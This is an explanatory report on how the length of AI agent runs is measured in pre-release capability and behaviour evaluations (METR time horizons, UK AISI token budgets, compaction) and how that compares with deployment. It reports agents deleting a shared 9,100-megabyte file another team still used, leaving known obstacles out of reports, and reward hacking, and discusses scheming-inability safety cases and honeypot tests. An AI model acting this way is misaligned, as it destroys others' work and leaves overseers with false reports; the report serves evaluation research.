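# How long AI agents run in safety evaluations and in real deployment

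## What counts as the length of an agent's run

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer as well as writing text. After one instruction from a person, it may read files, run programs, search the web and send messages for minutes or hours before it stops. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff and outside evaluators test the model as an agent to find dangerous abilities and undesirable behavior. Most runs in these pre-deployment evaluations last minutes or hours, but some agents in ordinary use work for a day or more. Anyone who relies on the tests needs to know whether a finding of no problems in short runs holds for long ones. This is harder to judge because people measure the length of a run in units that do not convert into one another.

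### How an agent works

Anthropic found no agreed definition of an agent, so *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working one: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. A language model by itself only produces text from text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gathers the inputs, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back.

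*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. Software then converts this text into tokens, the numbered fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold executes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no further tool calls. Each pass through the loop is a step, and a single instruction can lead to hundreds of steps.

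Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* counts any test of an agent as a test of both the model and the scaffold, because the two produce the agent's behaviour together. A developer that changes the scaffold between testing and release has, strictly speaking, tested a different agent from the one it releases.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

In an evaluation, an agent works on a task in a controlled environment and is graded under a fixed rule. A run is one attempt, from the first instruction until the agent stops or is stopped. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results during the run. Graders can look at the trajectory or the outcome, and the two may not match. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports at the end of its trajectory that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

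Evaluators use such runs to measure two properties, capabilities and propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may be able to instruct someone in building a bioweapon but refrain from giving those instructions.

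A capability evaluation has to get the agent to try, with good tools and enough time, whereas a propensity evaluation has to let the agent choose whether to act. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents that choice in simulated workplace roles. It provides access to dangerous capabilities, so that ability is not in doubt, and adds messages that increase the pressure while the task remains unfinished.

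The results support different safety claims. Developers increasingly present these claims in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a given setting. Capability results support an inability argument, such as the one Google DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could covertly cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as a top human and sufficiently aware of its own situation. It then uses tests on proxy tasks to show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. The argument doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned, which would be harder.

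Developers can rely on a model's inability to do harm only for a time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, treats inability as a solid basis for a safety case but warns that developers cannot ultimately rely on such general arguments alone, since models will probably pass general capability tests before they pass tests for specific risks. Once a model can do harm, its developer can argue that safeguards would stop it or that it would not do the harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the second argument, claiming that the system will not pursue egregious harm "despite being able to do so". That claim requires evidence about the system's propensities. Regulators have begun to ask for such evidence too. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice expects providers of AI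 models to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

Run length affects claims about what an agent can do differently from claims about what it tends to do. A short run can understate what an agent could do with more time, but one success is enough to establish an ability. A claim about propensity covers every run, including those nobody observed. Anthropic describes two statistics that show the difference. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The claim that an agent never breaks a rule is like the second statistic because it requires every run to comply, so it becomes harder to sustain as the agent is used more.

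Propensities also shift with circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that when agents meet unfamiliar agents from other organisations, evaluations based on historical data become outdated as the environment changes, and the deployer has to rely on capability instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions behind any inference from questionnaires to real behaviour: that a tendency carries over from the bare model to the model in a scaffold, and that it carries over from one situation to another. Agentic tests depend less on the first assumption, but the second still matters for long runs because the four-hundredth step, with hours of earlier results in the prompt, is a different situation from the fourth.

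Some evidence suggests that tendencies do carry over. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate, and that propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. But the paper estimated those propensities from three-option multiple-choice questions, so the result is encouraging about transfer between tasks but is not evidence about transfer from short runs to long ones.

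### Clock time, turns and sessions

Elapsed time, the clock time from the start of a run to its end, is the most natural measure of length but one of the least stable. The same model can run at different speeds. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. An agent can also hand parts of a job to subagents that work in parallel, which shortens the clock time without reducing the work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose capability tests are among the most widely cited, gives this instability as its reason for not reporting how long agents take in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

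A turn is the work an agent does from one human message until it next stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. Anthropic times the turns of Claude Code, its coding agent, this way, and Bolin uses the word in the same sense. Anthropic uses it more loosely in its guide to evaluations, which describes agents that call tools over many turns, so that a turn is close to a step. A test of "100 turns" may therefore involve a hundred exchanges with a person, or one instruction followed by a hundred tool calls, and only the second is a long stretch of unsupervised work.

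A session is a series of turns that share one conversation or working state. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* describes it as the history that accumulates while an agent works, which the software saves to disk. A user can return to a session later, and the agent resumes with the files and decisions from before. A new session starts with an empty history, though Claude Code can carry some notes over through a memory feature. The time from a session's start to its end depends mostly on the user's habits, since the agent may be idle for nearly all of it.

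### Tokens and human hours

Tokens come closer to measuring the amount of work, but the total depends on which tokens are counted. At every step, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far. If each of *n* steps adds *a* tokens, the final conversation is *na* tokens long, but the model has received roughly *an*²/2 tokens over the run. Bolin notes that providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing and reusing earlier results, so computation grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than its square. Either total is a valid description of the run. Evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, cap their test runs with a token budget, and readers need to know which tokens each budget counts before they can compare two of them.

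Human task time is the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR uses it to define an agent's time horizon, which is the human task time at which the agent has a predicted success rate of, usually, 50%. METR says the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean eight hours of independent work by the agent, though people often read it that way. In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors described the time horizon as the serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate.

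An agent can finish a task in far less time than people would need. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe, an early tester of Claude Fable 5, reported that the model took one day to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand.

METR's definition also requires the work to be "serial", meaning that it can't be split among people working in parallel. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, METR explains, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a long task in METR's sense, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

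### What the agent still has in view

An agent in such a task has to keep track of what came before, but its model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. It covers the instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results and the text the model is generating. Anthropic's current leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, have windows of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. A larger window only partly solves the problem, because accuracy and recall decline as it fills.

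Longer runs depend on compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier conversation and the scaffold replaces the original with that summary so work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how a developer can keep the most recent turns word for word and compact again whenever the conversation grows too long. After several rounds, the early part of a run may survive only as a summary of a summary.

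What compaction removes depends on the scaffold. Claude Code reloads most of the material present at the start of a session, including the project's main instruction file. It then re-reads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, replacing any file above 5,000 tokens with a reference to its location. Rules that apply only to certain folders enter the conversation when the model opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them along with everything else. An agent may therefore start work with the exact wording of a restriction and continue with only a paraphrase, or without the restriction at all.

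The compacted history that Bolin describes in Codex includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Outside reviewers of a trajectory cannot inspect this item.

Evaluators can reproduce compaction in tests. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several strategies available in its evaluation software, Inspect, including the provider's own method and a summary written by a model. A test that ends before the context window fills uses none of them. If a test uses a different strategy from the deployed product, the agent works from different material than it would in the product.

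### One task with three lengths

Suppose that at ten o'clock on Monday a developer asks an agent to move a company's billing code to a new database library, a job that would take a skilled engineer eight hours. The agent works until half past eleven, reports that it has finished and stops. The developer leaves the session open, returns at ten on Wednesday and asks one question, which the agent answers in a few seconds. The Monday run takes 600 steps, and each step adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. Whenever the conversation reaches one million tokens, the scaffold compacts it into a summary of negligible length.

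| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Human task time | 8 hours |
| Elapsed time of the run | 90 minutes |
| Steps in the run | 600 |
| Tokens, each counted once | 3 million |
| Tokens, counted afresh at every step | about 300 million |
| Compactions during the run | 2 |
| Length of the session | 2 days |

Suppose a deployed agent works for 90 minutes on a job that would take a person eight hours, in a session that lasts two days. An evaluator then gives the same agent the same job as a test, and the run is identical. A report could still show a false gap between the two runs if it used a different measure for each. Comparing the test's 90 minutes of work with the two-day deployed session would make real use seem 32 times longer than testing. Testing would seem more than five times longer than real use if the report instead compared the eight hours a person would need for the test with the agent's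 90 minutes of work in deployment.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose another customer's agent works for eight hours by the clock, and the evaluator's test of "eight-hour tasks" lasted 90 minutes. The shared label makes the two seem to match perfectly. At the test's pace, however, the customer's agent takes 3,200 steps, adds 16 million tokens and goes through 15 compactions, compared with two in the test.

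The best unit depends on the purpose. Steps are the natural way to count an agent's chances to do something wrong. Elapsed time matters for supervision because it limits how often a person can check on the agent, and the number of compactions indicates how far the agent has moved from its original instructions. Human task time is the right measure of difficulty but a poor guide to the other three concerns. The two days the session sat idle can matter too, because Anthropic has Claude Code compact some conversations that users leave idle. The agent that answers on Wednesday may therefore be working from a summary of Monday's conversation.

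Many short runs do not add up to a long one in any of these units. A hundred runs of 600 steps contain as many steps as one run of 60,000, but none of them reaches step 601. Suppose an evaluator finds no misbehaviour in many runs of at most 600 steps, and the same agent, in the same scaffold, is then deployed for runs of 6,000 or 60,000 steps. What can the evaluator infer about the chance that the agent misbehaves at least once in such a run?

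## How long METR's and the UK AI Security Institute's capability tests run

METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test agents on long tasks. METR sorts tasks by how long they take humans, while UK AISI limits how many tokens an agent may use. Neither figure measures how long the agent runs. A rough conversion suggests that agents need at most a few hours for most tasks in METR's original suite, and that UK AISI's highest token limits allow runs of a day or two.

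### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the time horizon, a metric that expresses what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. To calculate it, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete its tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the human task time. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

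The contractors start each task without background knowledge, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

An agent attempts each task six times. Each run takes many steps and ends when the agent finishes or reaches a token or time limit. METR checks whether the token budget was sufficient and looks for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent scored well without doing the task as intended. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

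METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of how long the task takes a human. Under this model, the odds of success on a task that takes a human time *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are one to one when *t* equals *h*. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% time horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*).

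The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for that model. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks lasting about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

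The curve also gives Opus 4.5 about a 22% chance of completing a task that would take a person 40 hours. METR had too few tasks of that length to check this prediction, but it is a good reason not to treat a five-hour horizon as a ceiling on what the model can do.

An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks close to its 50% horizon in length. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the attempts would mostly help with the mixed group.

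The logistic model assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

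### The limits of METR's task suite

METR can only measure an agent's horizon if the suite includes tasks the agent fails. Most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best agents were starting to complete nearly all of them.

In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper end of the interval on the old suite was 1,268 minutes.

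The new suite was almost immediately too easy to measure the next models reliably. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR little basis for an upper bound. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

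The mix of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed task suites. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to set a safety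 threshold at a particular number of hours.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR tests models on contrived tasks and compares them with a very small, biased sample of people, so the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or pose severe risks. METR acknowledges much of the criticism of its tasks, which are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalize a mistake. This is a serious problem for predictions about jobs, but it matters less for some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer system, where the goal is clear and the attacker can tell whether an attempt has worked.

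METR does not publish how long its agents' runs last, but the agents are typically several times as fast as people, so the times can be roughly estimated. Agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions, look up less and often write working code at the first attempt. An agent four times as fast as the contractors would finish an eight-hour task in two hours, and a task at METR's 16-hour limit in four. METR also says that the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should take about a day altogether if there are no technical problems. If most runs happen in parallel, even the slowest can't last much longer than a day.

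### METR's November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title states both findings. METR added more open-ended tasks, along with some whose estimated human task times are much longer than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

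The length of tasks that leading models can complete has kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is about 40 hours, so an agent working at four times human speed would need around ten hours for such a task, compared with about two hours for the hardest tasks in most of the original suite. The ten-hour figure is a guess, since the speed ratio comes from METR's experience with shorter tasks and may not hold for longer ones.

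Models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR grades newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, while the models of a year ago were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

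OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at its researchers' own tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

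*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates real ability. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. The essay puts the equivalent for real internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used as the baseline, since a company's own experts work faster than contractors new to a project. People had estimated this difference in speed at up to tenfold, but the essay finds a gap of more than 30-fold.

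These results make it less likely that an agent could complete any week-long project it was given. They are weaker evidence that it could not do harm over a week, because OpenAI counts a run as a failure if the agent did not deliver what the researcher wanted, and an agent can still do a lot of damage in a failed run.

### What happens when UK AISI raises the token budget

METR has struggled to find tasks that are long enough. UK AISI has focused on the risk that evaluators stop an agent before it has had a fair chance at the task.

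Evaluators limit tokens, steps, time or money to keep tests affordable. These limits mattered little when agents got stuck early and gained almost nothing from a larger budget. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that newer models gain more from larger budgets. UK AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its own private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps, which it calls turns. Both used compaction or something similar.

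Recent models solved more tasks when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. On about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

In July, UK AISI followed this with a broader study, *More compute, more capability*, which estimates 80% time horizons for its narrow cyber tasks. In these capture-the-flag tasks, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a system. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. With the same increase in tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The models were the same at both budgets, so the whole difference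 came from when the evaluator stopped the run.

The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A small budget therefore underestimates the newest models most, and those are the models evaluators most need to understand before release.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the technical work behind much of this. The researchers tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public benchmarks. Every agent used the same scaffold, which compacted the conversation whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Agents could submit up to 999 answers in a run. They learned whether each answer was correct in half the runs, and only that the software had saved it in the rest.

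The table compares typical budgets in published tests with UK AISI's caps. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | UK AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
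| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, at 1.3 points, but the study raised the upper end of the benchmark's usual token budget by only about a third. For its size, that increase helped almost as much as the extra tokens did on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. McFadyen and colleagues nonetheless describe both software benchmarks as having little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. Individual models differed widely from the averages, so the last column is only a rough guide.

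On HealthBench, by contrast, a larger token budget barely helped. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, small budgets understate hacking ability more than most other skills.

The paper equates 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro with about 16 million tokens, and a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench with about 7.3 million. At those rates, a run that used all 50 million tokens would take about 780 steps and 23 hours. A run of 100 million tokens, the largest cap in the study, would take about 1,560 steps and nearly two days. These durations could easily be several times shorter or longer with a different model or provider, and a run ends sooner if the agent succeeds before reaching the cap.

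These budgets count the whole conversation again at every step, so a test that uses 50 million tokens involves far less work than generating 50 million tokens of new text.

### How many tokens a long task needs

UK AISI also looked at whether longer tasks need larger token budgets. For each task that some agent had solved, it compared the fewest tokens used in any run with the time the task takes a human. The data cover 78 of UK AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks.

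The number of tokens an agent needs, *T*, rises with the time a human takes to do the task, *t*, as a power law, *T* = *c* × *t*^*α*, where *c* is a constant and *α* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the minimum token budget by between 1.6 and 2. Any fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so the agent appears unable to handle them even if it only needed more tokens.

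The power law does not predict how much an agent's horizon will grow when the token cap rises. Under the power law, raising the cap 20-fold, such as from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, should bring tasks about 20 to 70 times longer within reach, but the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks grew only sevenfold. This does not contradict the power law, which describes the fewest tokens used in a successful run, because an agent with enough tokens can still fail for other reasons.

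As an illustration, UK AISI says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. The last step does not fit the exponent very well. If *α* is at most 1, a 40-hour task uses at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, so it would reach a billion only if the one-hour task used at least 25 million. Either the illustration overstates the tokens used in long tests or the exponent is too low for long tasks. The exponent may well be too low, because the data leave out tasks that no agent solved within its cap, and these probably include some of the tasks that need the most tokens.

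The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network for an agent to attack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model that UK AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete it with a larger budget.

More tokens helped some models more than others. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones with a cap of 100 million tokens, scoring them by how many of its 32 steps they completed. Three were still improving at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, stopped improving earlier, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Claude Mythos Preview also levelled off, but at a high score. The version they tested was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's cyber ranges from start to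 finish.

The largest token budget that UK AISI mentions comes from MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not make on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### What a failed attempt shows

Failed attempts are the main evidence that an agent cannot do a task, but a failure with a small token budget shows only that the agent did not succeed within that budget. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

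An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Evaluations are expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, but someone who wants to break into one system pays for only one task. The same money will probably buy more tokens next year.

Studies with time limits also suggest that an evaluator who sets a short limit could mistake slowness for inability. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. When the researchers gave one agent 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let it test its drafts on the other model and adjust them, and reasoning alone could not replace this testing. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that most of the difference between two scaffolds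 disappeared when the slower one had more time.

Some evidence also suggests that extra budget soon stops helping. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that were assigned to improve another model through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their initial strategy even when the task needed a different one. UK AISI notes that METR's results suggest gains at large budgets may not continue for all software tasks.

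Several separate attempts may use extra tokens better than one longer run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept producing better solutions, but at the largest budgets they improved less than they would have with independent fresh attempts using the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget over several attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks where the agent has to build on its earlier actions. An evaluator who wants to rule out an ability should therefore try both repeated attempts and long single runs, especially long runs when the feared task has many dependent steps, as an attack on a company's network does.

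A failed attempt is stronger evidence that an agent cannot do a task when its results stopped improving well before the cap and fresh attempts did not help. It is weak evidence when the results were still improving when the evaluator stopped the run. Even when results level off, the finding applies only to the scaffold and tools tested, because a better scaffold might get the agent past the point where it stalled.

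If METR's tidy tasks make agents look more able than they are in messy work, as critics say, a developer that relies on the results will tend to be too cautious. Small token budgets can cause the opposite, more dangerous error, because a model that runs out of tokens can look safe.

### Longer tasks and larger budgets

The simplest remedy is to replace the single score with a capability curve, which shows how success changes as the budget grows. UK AISI wants evaluators to publish this curve along with the hardest tasks the agent reached and how reliably it solved them. Readers can then see whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the cap on its budget. UK AISI already tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

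UK AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test by raising the token cap until the model stops solving more difficult tasks. The budget would need regular revision, since newer models keep making use of tokens that older ones wasted. It would also need some margin, because an agent can go a long time without visible progress before solving a difficult task.

The third proposal is to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets. This looks feasible given the steady gains in the March study. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, an evaluator can extend the line. *When Agents Slow Down* found that gains shrank at the largest budgets, so a straight line could overestimate results there. A forecast could also be too low. If an evaluator had recorded only whether agents completed The Last Ones, every run with a smaller budget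 would have counted as a failure, leaving no trend to extend. Scoring the 32 intermediate steps gives evaluators partial progress to forecast from. UK AISI lists the accuracy of such forecasts as an open question.

Large budgets are of little use without tasks that need them, and such tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding fifty 32-hour tasks to METR's suite, with two people timed on each. The timing alone would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. This expense helps explain why METR estimated, rather than measured, the human times for most of its long tasks.

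METR has also tried a measure that needs no fixed task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model and could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress. Such a test can run for as long as the agent has money, so the evaluator doesn't have to keep finding harder tasks. However, METR has applied the measure to only one project so far and considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

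UK AISI has tested the link between tokens and human time only in cybersecurity and software, where the results vary widely around the trend, and it describes human time as an imperfect measure of difficulty. The March study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a higher average score does not guarantee that an agent has kept all its earlier abilities.

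Larger token budgets also produce fewer long runs than the caps suggest. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their answers were correct, each run ended at the first fully correct answer. If an agent solved a task with 3 million tokens under a 30-million-token cap, the test didn't show what it would have done with the remaining 27 million. Stopping there is enough to establish an ability, but a deployed agent that finishes one job may go straight on to the next.

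## How long the tests of an agent's behaviour run before release

UK AISI can report how long an agent takes in its tests of what the agent can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the OpenAI model broke into the institute's most difficult simulated network in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours. For tests of how an agent tends to behave, evaluators usually report the share of scenarios or runs in which it misbehaved. That share has no unit of time, so applying it to a day of real work requires knowing how much work a test run contained.

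### How a behaviour test works

In a propensity evaluation, an agent gets a task and an opportunity to misbehave, and a grader checks what it did. The opportunity may be an obstacle, such as a denied permission that blocks the honest route, or a temptation, such as an unprotected file of answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from Gray Swan, an AI security company. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

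Software can grade part of this example by checking whether the file still exists. Other misconduct leaves less obvious evidence, so evaluators rely on people or language models to read the trajectory. Efroni (2026) writes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. As an alternative, Efroni took tasks from an existing benchmark of terminal work and added shortcuts whose use software can detect. The method should suit long runs, because nobody has to read thousands of steps to find the cheating. But the software detects only the shortcuts that the evaluator planted, and an agent that works for longer has more time to find others.

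According to OpenAI's post on how it measures alignment, its tests for GPT-6.2 check whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, destroy or expose data, carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, or violate OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour. Individual tests are narrower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes one on respecting warnings, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one in which the agent works on difficult hacking problems and should decline to exploit a honeypot, a weakness planted as bait.

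*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for these models, the document that describes their testing. According to the card, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters especially for long runs, because someone who returns after a day has little besides the report to go on, while someone who watches an agent for ten minutes may notice the obstacle anyway.

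### Why the scenario starts near the decision

Evaluators have good reasons to start a scenario close to the decision they want to test. In the build-cache example, the request leads directly to that decision because an agent cannot free up space without choosing what to delete.

Tests are short mainly because of cost. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 54,000 steps. If the agent reaches the decision being tested and settles it within 30 steps, the budget covers 1,800 runs. If the agent first does 3,000 steps of ordinary work, it covers only about 18, and an agent that misbehaves in 3% of runs would more likely than not get through all 18 without a failure. The long runs would also use more tokens for the same total number of steps, because their conversations grow longer.

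Short scenarios also make models easier to compare. Two models that work freely for hours will have written different code and met different problems by the time the temptation appears. Some models will avoid it by taking a different route. Starting both models at the same point removes those differences. Short scenarios also give the grader less to read.

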